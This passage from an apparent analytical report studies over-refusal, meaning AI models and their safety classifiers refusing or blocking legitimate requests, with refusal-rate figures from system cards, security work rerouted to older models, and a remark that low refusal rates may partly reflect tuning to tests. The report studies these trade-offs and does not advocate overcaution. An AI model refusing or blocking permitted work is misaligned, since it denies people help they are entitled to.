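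The same models became better at refusing harmful requests. Anthropic's *Claude 4 1 System Card* reports that the share of harmful requests that got a harmless response rose from 97.27 per cent for Opus 4 to 98.76 per cent for Opus 4.1. The commentary gives 99.78 per cent for Opus 4.5. If the tests are comparable, harmful responses fell by about 1 percentage point between Opus 4.1 and 4.5, while needless refusals rose by 0.1 points. That looks worthwhile for most purposes, but Opus 4.5 was more cautious as well as more capable.

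In 2026, Anthropic reported very low rates of needless refusal for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The card for Opus 5 puts that model's rate among the lowest of any recent model, and the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 also describes needless refusals as rare. But results for coding agents varied. Sonnet 5 refused malicious cybersecurity requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but it also refused more legitimate ones. Opus 5.5 helped with harmless and ambiguous security tasks more often than any other model in Anthropic's comparison, but it also refused malicious requests least often. Both results look like shifts along a trade-off between caution and helpfulness, rather than signs that the models got better at telling good requests from bad ones.

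OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra handled harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5, and was less likely to refuse harmless ones or add unnecessary warnings. This is the clearest evidence among these cards that a newer model can lose less through caution without becoming less safe. It doesn't show that greater capability caused the improvement, because OpenAI also changed the safety training.

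### Capability can make developers more cautious

Many refusals come from classifiers, separate programs that check requests and block those that look dangerous. When a model becomes capable of more serious harm, its developer has a reason to block more requests. Anthropic gave this reason for a wider safety margin on Opus 5.5's cybersecurity classifiers. It calls the wider margin temporary while it works to reduce false alarms. Anthropic made the same choice for Fable 5.1 and acknowledged that the model's classifiers would still block some harmless uses. Fable 5.1's classifiers caused fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch, but were still more likely to block a request than Opus 5's.

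In this area, greater capability can raise both the abstention rate and the value of acting. If the successor in the example abstained on 30 per cent of its tasks instead of 10 per cent, its loss would be 900 instead of 300.

The design of a model's safeguards can matter more than its general capability. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, reports that Opus 5's classifiers trigger 85 per cent less often than Fable's, though the two models perform similarly on many tasks. One reason is that Opus 5's safeguards let users look for vulnerabilities in source code. Anthropic also didn't train Opus 5 specifically for cybersecurity, and Opus 5 is much worse than Mythos 5 at exploiting the vulnerabilities it finds.

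When a request is blocked, another model may still answer it. Anthropic reroutes most cybersecurity tasks from Opus 5.5 to the older Opus 4.8, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026). The loss is then the difference between the two models' work, which could be large for long tasks. In one early test, Opus 5.5 audited and repaired 200,000 lines of code in less than three hours, while Opus 5, which is newer than Opus 4.8, took more than 20 hours. But this is a single test on a different kind of task, and the two models may answer short questions equally well.

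Developers can also reduce the loss without a more capable model, by finding out more about users and applying caution more selectively. Anthropic plans to give verified security professionals broader access to Opus 5.5, and biologists can apply to a similar programme if its safeguards impede their work. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as a potential risk.

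### Is there a consistent trend?

The evidence doesn't show that losses from caution generally shrink as systems become more capable. The most consistent finding is that larger models and longer reasoning do little to help systems abstain on unanswerable questions, but this is mainly evidence that errors persist. Needless refusals are rare in developers' tests, though they have risen with some releases and fallen with others.

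Changes in the tests make it hard to compare generations of models. OpenAI warns that scores from earlier system cards are generally not comparable with its latest results, because it has changed its policies, test questions and grading methods. It also builds its hardest safety tests from cases that existing models handled badly, so the error rates on those tests don't represent ordinary use. Developers run most of these tests on their own models and use the results to adjust training, so a low refusal rate may partly reflect tuning for that kind of test.

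The tests also measure only part of the system. OpenAI ran its safety evaluations on Astra without the surrounding safeguards, and Anthropic did the same when it tested Opus 5.5 as a coding agent. A model can therefore refuse very rarely while classifiers still block many of its users' requests.

None of these sources measures how much more a system could have achieved on the requests it declined, so the total loss could have grown even where refusal rates fell. If all requests are equally valuable and no fallback does harm, refusing 0.23 per cent of requests loses at most 0.23 per cent of the total value. But refusals are concentrated in a few fields. A security researcher without special access gets the older model for most tasks, even if Opus 5.5 rarely refuses anyone else.
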